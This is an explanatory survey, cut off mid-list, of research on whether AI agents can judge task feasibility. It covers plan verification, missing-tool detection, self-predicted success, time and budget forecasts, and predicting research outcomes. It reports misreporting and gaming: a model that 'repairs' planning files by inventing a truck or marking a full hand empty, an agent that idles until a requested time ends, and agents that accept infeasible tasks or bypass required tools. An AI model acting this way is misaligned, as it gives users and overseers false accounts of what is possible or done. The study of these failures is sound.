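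All these verdicts depend on the PDDL matching the real situation. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a robot that pours water into an upside-down glass. If the PDDL requires only that the robot be holding a jug and standing near a glass, the plan is valid. Lu and colleagues showed in a simulated kitchen how easily an ordinary executability check can miss this sort of error.

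VerifyLLM tries to fill such gaps, which VAL can't check for, with a language model's general knowledge. The model looks at each action alongside a few of the actions before and after it, and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or add a missing step before it. In one plan for making tea, the robot heats water, prepares a cup and pours, but never adds tea. VerifyLLM adds a tea bag before the water and removes an unnecessary second pour. But it always returns a revised plan, so it can't report that the task is impossible.

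A mistake in the file can also make a feasible task look unsolvable. If someone forgets to record that the hand starts empty, the three-block problem has no solution, because the hand can never pick anything up. A planner could prove that the problem as written has no solution, but this wouldn't show that the task is impossible with real blocks.

This is a practical problem for systems in which a language model writes the PDDL. When the planner finds no solution, *PDDLCoder* (2026) prompts the model to fix the files and reply only with new PDDL. That makes sense if the model left out a fact. But if the user's request is impossible, the model has no way to report this, and it may "repair" the files by adding a truck that does not exist or marking a full hand as empty. The planner would then return a plan that is valid for the changed files but not for the user's actual situation. Someone needs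 to check that each changed fact is true before accepting a repair.

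## Do agents know when a task is beyond their tools, ability or time?

A PDDL file lists every action that a planner may use. An agent that books flights or repairs software has no complete description of its situation. It receives a request and some tools, and must judge whether the tools are sufficient, whether it can use them well enough, and whether it can finish before its time or money runs out. An agent with every tool it needs may still write faulty code, or write good code too late.

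### Taking away the tools that matter

If researchers delete a tool at random, the agent may never have needed it, so the task may still be feasible. FeasiGen, the method that Cheng and colleagues use to make tasks infeasible, starts from runs that worked:

1. Collect tasks that come with a fixed list of tools, so that an agent cannot go looking for others.
2. Have several agents attempt each task, keep the successful runs, and list the tools that each run used.
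3. Find the tools that appear on every list.
4. Remove those tools, and give the task to the agents under test.

Suppose three agents each pay an electricity bill. The first looks up the bill, checks the account balance and pays. The second looks up the bill and pays. The third finds the amount in an old message and pays. The payment tool is the only one used in all three runs, so FeasiGen removes it and leaves the others.

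The researchers took their successful runs from GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They began with 2,327 tasks from four existing datasets, which range from single function calls to conversations with airline customers, and ended with 1,036 infeasible ones. They then tested nine models, instructing each in the prompt to check first whether the available tools were sufficient and to reply "STOP" if they were not. The table shows five of the nine, with each figure averaged over the four datasets.

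| Model | Original tasks completed | Infeasible tasks falsely accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most original tasks but accepted more than half of the infeasible ones. The customer service tasks were the hardest to judge, with false acceptance rates from 25.2% to 99.1%. Mistakes also used more tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped correctly and about 6,000 when it carried on.

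Reasoning lowered the false acceptance rates of two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models by 14.6 percentage points each, but raised the largest model's rate from 40.0% to 44.7%. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try, when it should have stopped.

### Was the task really infeasible?

A task may not require a tool that three successful agents all used, because there may be another way to complete it that none of them took. Such alternatives accounted for about half of the roughly 5% of labels that the human checkers rejected. In two other cases, the removed tool would have looked up something the user had already supplied, such as an account ID. When FeasiGen removed several tools at once, the checkers judged only whether the whole set was essential, so some of the tools in it may have been irrelevant.

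It is also unclear how many of the false acceptances were errors of judgment. The researchers examined 100 of them by hand, and in 91 the agent had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They describe these answers as correct and suggest that the models had memorized the public datasets. However, the paper's count of "correctly completed" infeasible tasks for each model equals that model's total number of false acceptances, so it is hard to tell how many answers were right.

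The prompt had forbidden the models to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge. A model that does a sum without its missing calculator breaks that rule, but it was right to judge that it could find the answer. A model that judges it can pay the electricity bill without the missing tool is wrong, because the bill can't be paid using knowledge alone.

### Giving the decision to a planner

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between two models, a planner that decides what the task requires and an executor that calls the tools. They report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false acceptance rate, averaged over the four datasets, fell from 54.6% when it worked alone to 17.5% when it carried out plans by GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement may come from GPT-5.5's better judgment, since its rate was only 23.5% when it worked alone.

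Another pairing is harder to explain that way. Qwen3.5-122B accepted 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B, the pair accepted only 2.6%. Having two models that can each stop the run would explain part of the drop, since both would miss about 14% of the tasks if they made independent errors at their usual rates. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner notices a missing tool sooner because it has to list what the task needs before work starts.

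The planner may also have become more likely to reject tasks of any kind. The researchers ran these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so they didn't measure how many feasible tasks the pairs would have rejected. The paper gives each pair a combined score for both kinds of task, but the feasible part is the executor's success rate when working alone. This assumes that the planner never stops a feasible task. The paper doesn't report false rejections separately for single models either. The 2.6% is promising, but anyone considering such a pair would also need to know how often it rejects feasible tasks.

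### Overconfident, but better than chance

An agent with the right tools can still fail because the work is too difficult for it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict such failures. The researchers showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python problems and asked each model for the probability that it would solve each problem in a single attempt. In separate calls, they had the models attempt the problems.

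Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could nevertheless distinguish, better than chance, the problems they would solve from those they would not. These findings are compatible because overconfidence concerns the average level of the estimates, while discrimination concerns their order. Suppose a model attempts ten problems:

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
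| 95% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 75% | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The model predicts that it will solve 85% of the problems but solves 50%, so it is badly overconfident. Its estimates still help distinguish the problems it solves from those it fails. Among the 25 possible pairs of one solved and one failed problem, the solved problem has the higher estimate in 16, the estimates tie in eight, and the failed problem has the higher estimate in one. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 20/25, or 0.8.

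More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the researchers found no such trend among the Llama and GPT models. They had to switch reasoning off for this experiment, because a reasoning model could have solved the problem before giving its prediction. The results may therefore understate how well a model could predict with reasoning on.

### When a losing task looks worth attempting

Overconfidence does the most damage when an agent has to decide whether to try. If success earns *G*, failure costs *L* and the chance of success is *p*, the expected profit is

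*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

The task is worth attempting only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose a coding agent earns $1 for a correct program and loses $1 for an incorrect one, so it should accept a job if its chance of success is above 50%. Its real chance is 40%, but it estimates 70%. At 70%, it would gain an average of 0.70 − 0.30 = $0.40 per job, but at 40% it loses an average of 0.60 − 0.40 = $0.20. If it accepts 100 such jobs, it will lose about $20 instead of gaining the $40 its estimate implied.

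The inflated estimate changes the agent's decision only when the break-even chance of success lies between the real chance and the estimate. If failure cost $4, the agent would need a chance above 80%, so it would decline even at its estimate of 70%. If failure cost only 10 cents, the job would be worth attempting even at the real chance of 40%.

Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that they could accept or decline, with $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see the results of the ones it had accepted. The researchers repeated this with 512 sequences in which half of the contracts, on average, were beyond the model's ability. Accepting all of the contracts or none of them would therefore earn nothing on average. A model that perfectly predicted which contracts it could complete, and accepted only those, would average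 $0.50 per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose. Its AUROC had not improved, so it was no better at predicting which problems it could solve. In the ten-problem example, a model that accepts everything makes no money because its five gains cancel its five losses. With the same estimates, it makes $3 if it accepts only the problems it rates at 95%.

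All the models stayed overconfident after repeated failures, but their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. They generally accepted contracts when their stated chance of success was above some threshold, which was higher than 50%, and declined the rest. The researchers interpret this as risk aversion, though a model might also state 70% while acting on a lower, unstated estimate.

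The contracts were probably easier to judge than ordinary work. The researchers drew them from 271 problems that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that none had solved, which left out the borderline cases. The prompt also warned the models that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. A model that still lost money under these conditions would probably do worse with an ordinary list of jobs and no warning.

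*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, concludes that models' predictions of their own success seldom lead to reliable changes of strategy. The contracts suggest one reason. A model may act sensibly on its estimates of success and still choose badly because those estimates are too high.

### Does confidence improve during the work?

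Barkan and colleagues expected agents to learn whether a task was too difficult as they worked on it. They gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated successes from failures, rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly early on in tasks that they would complete, but it also rose gradually in the other tasks, which closed the gap. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling successes from failures as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

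None of these models is newer than GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more recent work also finds overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. How well a model can tell the tasks it will complete from those it will fail also depends heavily on the type of task. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 predicted its own success much better on command-line tasks than in retail customer service.

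Training can make an agent better at judging whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that plays text-based household games and states its confidence at every step. During training, the agent attempts each task several times, and its reward depends partly on how well its stated confidence matches the final outcomes. The training cut its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate.

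The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such an agent could help a user decide which tasks to give to a person, but would be less useful for deciding when to abandon a run that has gone wrong.

### How long will this take?

A task that an agent can complete is still infeasible if the agent cannot finish it in time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would need for 68 short tasks, such as writing a small program or summarizing a text, and then timed the models on them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models usually guessed too low, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration. The paper's headline result, that estimates were four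 to seven times too long, therefore applies only to the two OpenAI models.

Garikaparthi argues that models have read a lot about how long tasks take people but cannot observe their own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds to generate on one machine and 20 on another, and the prompt doesn't show which machine is running the model. When GPT-5 used more reasoning, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times. But the extra reasoning also made the work itself slower, which brought the actual time closer to the estimate, so GPT-5 had not necessarily become a better judge.

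Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. GPT-5 was right about only two of the 11 pairs in which the harder-sounding task was quicker. But some of those pairs differed by a fraction of a second, and the models were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, whose durations often differed by a factor of two to four. The random pairs are probably the better guide for someone scheduling an agent's work.

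Newer agents do better on longer tasks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks in areas including coding, office software and research. In separate runs, the agents did the tasks with no time limit. The study measured each error as a factor, so forecasts of 15 minutes and one hour for a half-hour task are both wrong by a factor of two. It also asked the agents to work for a set time, with results in the last two rows.

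| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median time taken | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Typical miss when forecasting | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| Typical forecast ÷ time taken | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss when told how long to work | 1.77× | 1.18× | 2.86× |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 39% | 63% | 4% |

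The factors of 3.8, 2.9 and 2.6 count forecasts that were too short as well as too long, so they are not directly comparable with Garikaparthi's figures. The row below them is closer to Garikaparthi's measure. By that measure, Sol overestimates by about three times, but Astra and Fable have only a mild bias, and most of their error is scatter in both directions. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would therefore make them much more accurate, but no single correction would improve the other two much.

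Overestimating how long a task will take leads to false rejections. If Sol has 10 minutes for a task that would take it 6, but predicts 15, it will wrongly conclude that it cannot finish.

### Working for an hour is a different skill

Fable was the best of the three at forecasting and the worst at working for a requested time. An agent asked to work for an hour can keep checking a clock and stop when the hour is up, without knowing how long the task needs. To make a forecast, the agent has to estimate before it starts, when it does not yet know which bugs it will meet.

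The agents seem to depend on clocks and timestamps to judge elapsed time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long a finished run had taken, its estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.07 if it could see the times in its logs and 5.38 if it couldn't.

An agent can also meet a requested time without doing useful work throughout. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time runs by Astra on tasks that involved using tools. In 11 of them Astra was still working on the task near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then slept until the time was up. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When the requested time was 16 times longer, it worked only 1.9 times longer. That makes Fable harder to direct, but it is little evidence of whether Fable could tell that a deadline was impossible.

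### Noticing that the budget will run out

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that judgment more directly, mostly with limits on tokens or turns instead of minutes. They recorded agents working without a budget, then replayed each run up to a given point and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or report that it could no longer finish within the budget. Asking during a replay kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

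In all four test environments, all five models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still treated success as possible in more than 70% of their estimates after the agent had used 60% of its budget. They warned of failure mainly in the last fifth of the budget, when stopping would save little.

This optimism about budgets seems to conflict with the overestimates of time in AgentTime, but the two studies used different models and measured different things. Models' training data contains many accounts of how many minutes a job takes a person, which may raise their time estimates, but very few of how many tokens a job takes an agent. An agent can also overestimate how long each step will take while underestimating how many steps it will have to repeat.

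Late warnings still had some value. Ending a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. For an agent that completes half of its tasks, a loss of four points would mean abandoning 8% of the runs that would have succeeded. Stopping early is worthwhile only if the tokens saved are worth more than the finished tasks lost.

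## Can models predict which research ideas and scientific claims will hold up?

A researcher may need weeks of work and a great deal of computing time to test a new idea for training a language model, whereas an agent that fixes a software bug can run the tests and learn within minutes whether the fix works. Many promising research ideas fail, so a model that could pick out the better ones in advance would save much of the work and computing time spent on testing, even if it were often wrong.

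Researchers test this ability in two ways. In a pairwise test, a model reads descriptions of two ideas and predicts which will score higher on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. In a claim test, the model reads one statement, for example that a certain alloy becomes superconducting at a certain temperature, and judges whether it is feasible. The model may use only knowledge from before the result.

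### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a pairwise test from ideas and results in AI conference papers. Both ideas in a pair were tested in the same paper, because different papers often use different settings, which makes their scores hard to compare. The idea that won on more of the paper's benchmarks counted as the better one. A language model described each idea without mentioning its results. For older methods that a paper included only for comparison, the model worked from the original publications, because authors may describe rival methods briefly or unfairly.

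The final test had 1,585 pairs that people had checked, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. With a tool that found and summarized relevant older papers, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 51.9% of pairs, and reasoning models such as o3 did about as well. Training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs raised its score to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

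For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 difficult pairs from their own field, and five people judged each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic would have raised the human total to 27, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. The system's lead of seven pairs, or two over the best experts, could easily shrink in a larger test.

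Wen and colleagues also tried the system on unpublished projects, some proposed by AI and some by people. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. In 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), the system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat an existing method. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how often the new idea won. If it lost in 21 cases, always predicting a loss would have been just as accurate.

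### How a two-way choice can score below 50%

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore showed each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. Under this rule, judges that know nothing about research can get very different scores:

| Judge | Expected score |
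|---|---|
| Always picks the idea shown first | 0% |
| Flips a coin each time | 25% |
| Always picks the longer description, when length has nothing to do with quality | 50% |

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used the same rule. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 20.13% before training and 77.1% after training on the outcomes of other pairs. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%.

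The jump from 20.13% to 77.1% reflects both more consistent answers and better judgment. A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right in both orders. If it is right in both orders for 20% of pairs, wrong in both for 20%, and changes its answer with the order for the other 60%, it is right half the time on average but scores only 20%. Training made Qwen3-8B much less sensitive to order, and it gave the same answer both ways for more than 85% of pairs. An equally consistent judge with no knowledge of research would score about 43% to 50%, which is a fairer baseline for the trained model than 20%. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1's 51.9% in the earlier study may be somewhat better than guessing, depending on how often its answers changed with the order.

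Mule and colleagues also tested the models on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The trained model scored only 45.7%, and its best version 49.1%. GPT-5 also fell, to 46.0%, so the new pairs were probably harder for any model, and the low scores are weak evidence that the training taught only about NLP. One likely reason for the difficulty is that the new pairs included ideas with nearly equal scores, which the main test left out. The best version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs, which shared no ideas with the training data, and this is better evidence that it had learned something general.

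### Favouring the new method

Authors usually publish a new method with results showing that it beats older ones, so a model could do well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy on pairs in which the newer idea won and pairs in which it lost. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas also made little difference.

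The researchers then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more mathematics. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut favored the winner and 68.5% where it favored the loser. The system may have relied partly on these shortcuts, but it was usually right even when they were misleading.

The models that Mule and colleagues trained did worse on this check. Most favoured newer ideas among the pairs with the largest score differences. One version, trained to explain its choices, sometimes wrote that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

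These checks cannot correct for the absence of unpublished ideas. A method that performs worse than every alternative seldom gets its own paper, so both datasets consist largely of ideas that worked fairly well somewhere. A model's ability to rank them may be weak evidence that it would recognize an idea that fails completely.

Ranking two ideas also doesn't show whether either is worth running, and publishing every failure wouldn't change that. If one idea would lower a system's score by two points and the other by five, a perfect judge would pick the first, but running it would still waste money. The test on unpublished projects avoided this problem because one option in each pair was the existing method.

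### Predicting first, then running

Ranking is more useful when an agent will run one of the options anyway and only has to choose which. Agents that do machine learning research usually write a program, run it for minutes or hours, and use the result to write a better one. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two such programs would score higher. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time when it reasoned before answering.

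Even running the programs was an imperfect guide to which would do better. Agents normally judge a program by its score on validation data, examples set aside for checking it during development. The program with the better validation score also did better on the final test in only 72.2% of pairs. The model's prediction took seconds and gave about half the improvement over guessing that hours of computation gave. The model was less impressive with longer lists, picking the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

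Zheng and colleagues built these predictions into an agent called ForeAgent, which writes ten candidate programs, compares them and runs only the most promising. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best results about six times faster than a similar agent without predictions. It also improved its standing against human contestants by an average of 6%.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, ran a larger test of 20 tasks, each run ten times. They had found that language models were unreliable at forecasting scores, so they used a model only to rank candidates. At each step, the agent wrote 15 programs, and the model compared them in a knockout tournament. Each run had 24 hours on one graphics processor. On the scale below, 0 is the worst result of any agent and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark appeared.

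| How the agent chose what to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model compared the programs and plans | 0.711 |
| A model also ran small pilot experiments first | 0.729 |
| The agent ran every candidate, but only the winner's time counted | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper limit that no real agent could reach in the time allowed. Comparing the candidates achieved about 42% of the possible improvement, and adding pilot experiments achieved about 70%. The version with pilots progressed slowly at first because they used up part of the 24 hours, but it later overtook the others. In a much shorter run, the pilots might not be worth the time they take.

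### Do better forecasts lead to better experiments?

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts of how much a change would help, as well as which change would help most. A world model predicts the consequences of an action, in this case the result of an experiment. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, such as training a small language model or making a larger one run faster. Each experiment changed a reference system and measured the gain. Since a gain of zero means no improvement, a good forecast could also show that no candidate was worth running.

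Wang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5's predicted ranking of the experiments with the true ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Across five settings, the average correlation was 0.51 when Claude had no past results and 0.77 when its prompt included records of earlier experiments from the same setting. In a separate test on five language-model training settings, records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

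In one setting, the researchers compared 13 models, and the worst model with records had a slightly higher correlation (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). Without records, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Knowledge of earlier results seems to have mattered more here than general reasoning ability.

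To find out whether these forecasts improved decisions, Wang and colleagues had each method choose three experiments from groups of 16. They measured the regret:

regret = best gain among all 16 − best gain among the three chosen.

If the best candidate would gain 2.0 points and the best of the chosen three gains 1.5, the regret is 0.5. Records from the same setting reduced Claude's regret by an average of 58%, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%.

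Better forecasts did not always produce better choices, as the three cases in the table show. In the first, the researchers compared Claude with a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments. Errors and regret are in tokens per second in the first row. In the other two, they are in bits per byte, which measures how well a language model predicts text.

| Setting and comparison | Average error | Rank correlation | Regret |
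|---|---|---|---|
| Running speed: look-up method → Claude with records | 13.18 → 1.34 | 0.62 → 0.88 | 1.62 → 2.53 |
| Marin: Claude without records → with records | 0.0094 → 0.0082 | 0.42 → 0.50 | 0.00074 → 0.00079 |
| OLMo3-190M: Claude without records → with records | 0.0079 → 0.0086 | 0.72 → 0.78 | 0.00164 → 0.00055 |

Claude forecast running speed far more accurately than the look-up method did, but its choices were worse. On OLMo3-190M, the records made Claude's forecasts slightly less accurate but its choices better. Forecasts and choices can differ in quality because average error covers every candidate, including many that nobody would choose, while regret depends only on finding one of the best.

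Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer project on a small language model, using experiments with known results. In each of eight rounds, Claude chose three of 16 new candidates to run. After all 24 choices, the best gain was 15.8% higher when Claude started with records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 11.6% higher when it started with records from other settings.

Better forecasts therefore led to better experiments on average, but the budget of 24 experiments did not include the 244 past experiments in the records. A laboratory that had to run those first would run about ten times as many experiments to prepare for the project as to carry it out. If the records already exist, the forecasts are cheap, at about $6 to score 16 candidates compared with about $127 for a typical experiment.

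Chance also affects which experiment looks best. When the researchers repeated the training of the unchanged OLMo3-100M reference model, the results had a standard deviation of 0.0054 bits per byte. In that setting, average regret was 0.0132 for random choice, 0.0028 for Claude without records, and 0.0007 for Claude with records. Claude clearly did better than random choice, but the records reduced its regret by only 0.0021, which is less than the standard deviation between identical runs.

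### Judging a single claim

In claim tests, the model judges each claim on its own instead of comparing two options. Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) built *MATTER-OF-FACT* by using a language model to generate 8,400 claims from papers on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. Each paper yielded matched claims, some true and some false or infeasible. Each claim has a date, and the model under test may use only information from before the source paper appeared. A materials scientist checked 100 of the claims against their sources and agreed with 93% of the labels at first, and with 99% after seeing the explanations.

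Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, reaching 72% accuracy with 20 solved examples in its prompt, when guessing would give 50%. All the models tested, which are now old, did better on qualitative claims than on claims about specific quantities. The best set-up scored 78% on the qualitative claims and 63% on the quantitative ones. Letting Claude write and run a short simulation lowered its overall accuracy to 63%, though the program had only ten minutes to run and Claude could not debug it.

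Set-ups with similar accuracy made very different errors. With the 20 examples, Claude had a false acceptance rate of 44% and a false rejection rate of 13%. Letting it also search older papers did not improve its accuracy, which was 71%, but lowered its false acceptance rate to 23% and raised its false rejection rate to 36%.

Even a model this unreliable could save a laboratory money. With the same search tool, OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 60% of feasible claims and 18% of infeasible ones. If an AI system generated 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 were right, a filter with o4-mini's error rates would pass 60 of the right ones and 1,782 of the wrong ones. The laboratory would run 1,842 experiments instead of 10,000 and still make 60 of the 100 discoveries. But about 97% of the experiments would fail, and the laboratory would miss the other 40 discoveries. This calculation assumes that o4-mini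 would judge real hypotheses as well as it judged claims that another model had written to be clearly wrong.

### New claims from experts

For *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) had ten materials scientists write 197 new claims instead of using published ones. The scientists rated their own claims from −2 (95% confident the claim is infeasible) to +2 (95% confident it is feasible). One claim describes superconducting alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum. The scientist who wrote it rated it −2 because iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic, and magnetism tends to destroy ordinary superconductivity.

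A second expert then rated each claim. The researchers measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. When the two experts disagreed about whether a claim was feasible, its author revised the wording and, if necessary, the rating. These revisions raised kappa from 0.56 to 0.74.

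The researchers tested three OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, without web search. The newer models did better, but all three agreed with the authors less than the second experts did. Part of that gap is by design, because the researchers wanted claims that would be difficult for models and that experts would agree on.

The answers are also expert opinions, since nobody tried to make the materials. If the experts share a mistaken belief, a model that doesn't share it will lose points. The experts found it much harder to write new feasible claims than infeasible ones, because the feasible ones tended to be obvious or impossible to settle without an experiment. SFBench may therefore contain few feasible claims that would surprise an expert, although these are the ones researchers would most like to find.

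### When more detail makes a claim look better

A proposal usually describes how it would be tested. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) studied how such details affect a model's judgment of whether a claim is feasible. The study gave five models 615 claims from Matter-of-Fact, either alone or with a summary of the source paper's experiments, its outcomes, or both. It also used the REASONS dataset, in which published work supports every claim, so the right answer is always "feasible". The table shows the models' accuracy.

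| Model | Matter-of-Fact: claim only | With experiments | With outcomes | REASONS: claim only | With experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 70% | 66% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 64% | 79% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 53% | 66% | 87% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 57% | 66% | 77% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 57% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

Descriptions of the experiments made four of the models, all but GPT-5.1, less accurate on Matter-of-Fact but more accurate on REASONS. The most likely explanation is that the descriptions made these models answer "feasible" more often, whether or not the claim was true. This is a risk for reviewers who use models to judge proposals, because a detailed test plan is not evidence that the test will succeed.

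Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that giving models outcomes helps more reliably than giving them experiments. But outcomes raised accuracy for only three of the five models, and by at most four percentage points, about as much as the results varied between repeated runs. All five models ended up between 64% and 66%, whereas o4-mini had reached 96% when Jansen and colleagues gave it the full source paper. The summaries of outcomes probably left out many of the facts needed to judge the claims.

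### Leaked results and missing failures

A model that has already seen a result can answer correctly without predicting it. When Jansen and colleagues removed the date limit from the search tool, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 71% to 90%. With the date limit in place, no prompt or tool they tried brought any model above 72%, so even a small leak of results could make a model that predicts poorly appear to predict very well.

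Results can also leak into a model's training data. Jansen and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on claims from before and after each model's training data ended, and it differed by only about one percentage point. Memory therefore probably did not help those models much. Newer models need their own check, because the test's most recent claims date from April 2025 and a model whose training data ends later may have been trained on every source paper. SFBench began with new claims, but its answers are now online too.

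Testing predictions against papers that have not yet appeared would prevent leaks, but it could measure something other than whether an idea works. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models for five research ideas and checked whether later papers pursued them. With the best type of prompt, the small Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 94.9% of cases, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1. The Qwen2.5 models also wrote broader ideas, which are easier to match. Even a precise match would show only that researchers had tried the idea, not that it had worked.

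Examples of failed research are harder to obtain than examples of successful research because scientific papers mostly report what worked. Jansen and colleagues therefore had to use a language model to invent their infeasible claims. The text that models learn from has the same gap. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that a literature with too few failed experiments is poor material for learning how ideas turn out to be wrong. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) predicts that models trained on such a literature will overestimate the chance of success. It proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing their forecasts with the outcomes, but does not report doing so.

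Laboratories could also keep records of their own failures. Wang and colleagues' records include changes that made the reference system worse. One was a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The variant had mostly helped in other settings, so the look-up method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte, but the reference system in this setting already used Muon. Without seeing any records, Claude predicted that the variant would make the system worse by 0.035 bits per byte, and the measured drop was 0.036.

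## Can models forecast whether ventures and large projects will succeed?

A new railway or company usually gets only one attempt, unlike a laboratory experiment, which can be repeated if the result looks wrong. That attempt may take ten years, and its success depends on customers, suppliers and governments as well as on the plan. People have a poor record of forecasting such projects, and language models may make the same mistakes because they learned largely from what people wrote.

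### Why people underestimate projects

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks have taken longer. Later definitions also cover underestimating costs and risks, and overestimating benefits.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story of a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. When the members estimated how long they still needed, their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the expert could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used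 the curriculum.

The first estimates took the inside view, in which people imagine the steps of their own project and the obstacles they might meet. The outside view starts from how similar projects turned out. Reference-class forecasting makes the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a class of similar projects that have finished.
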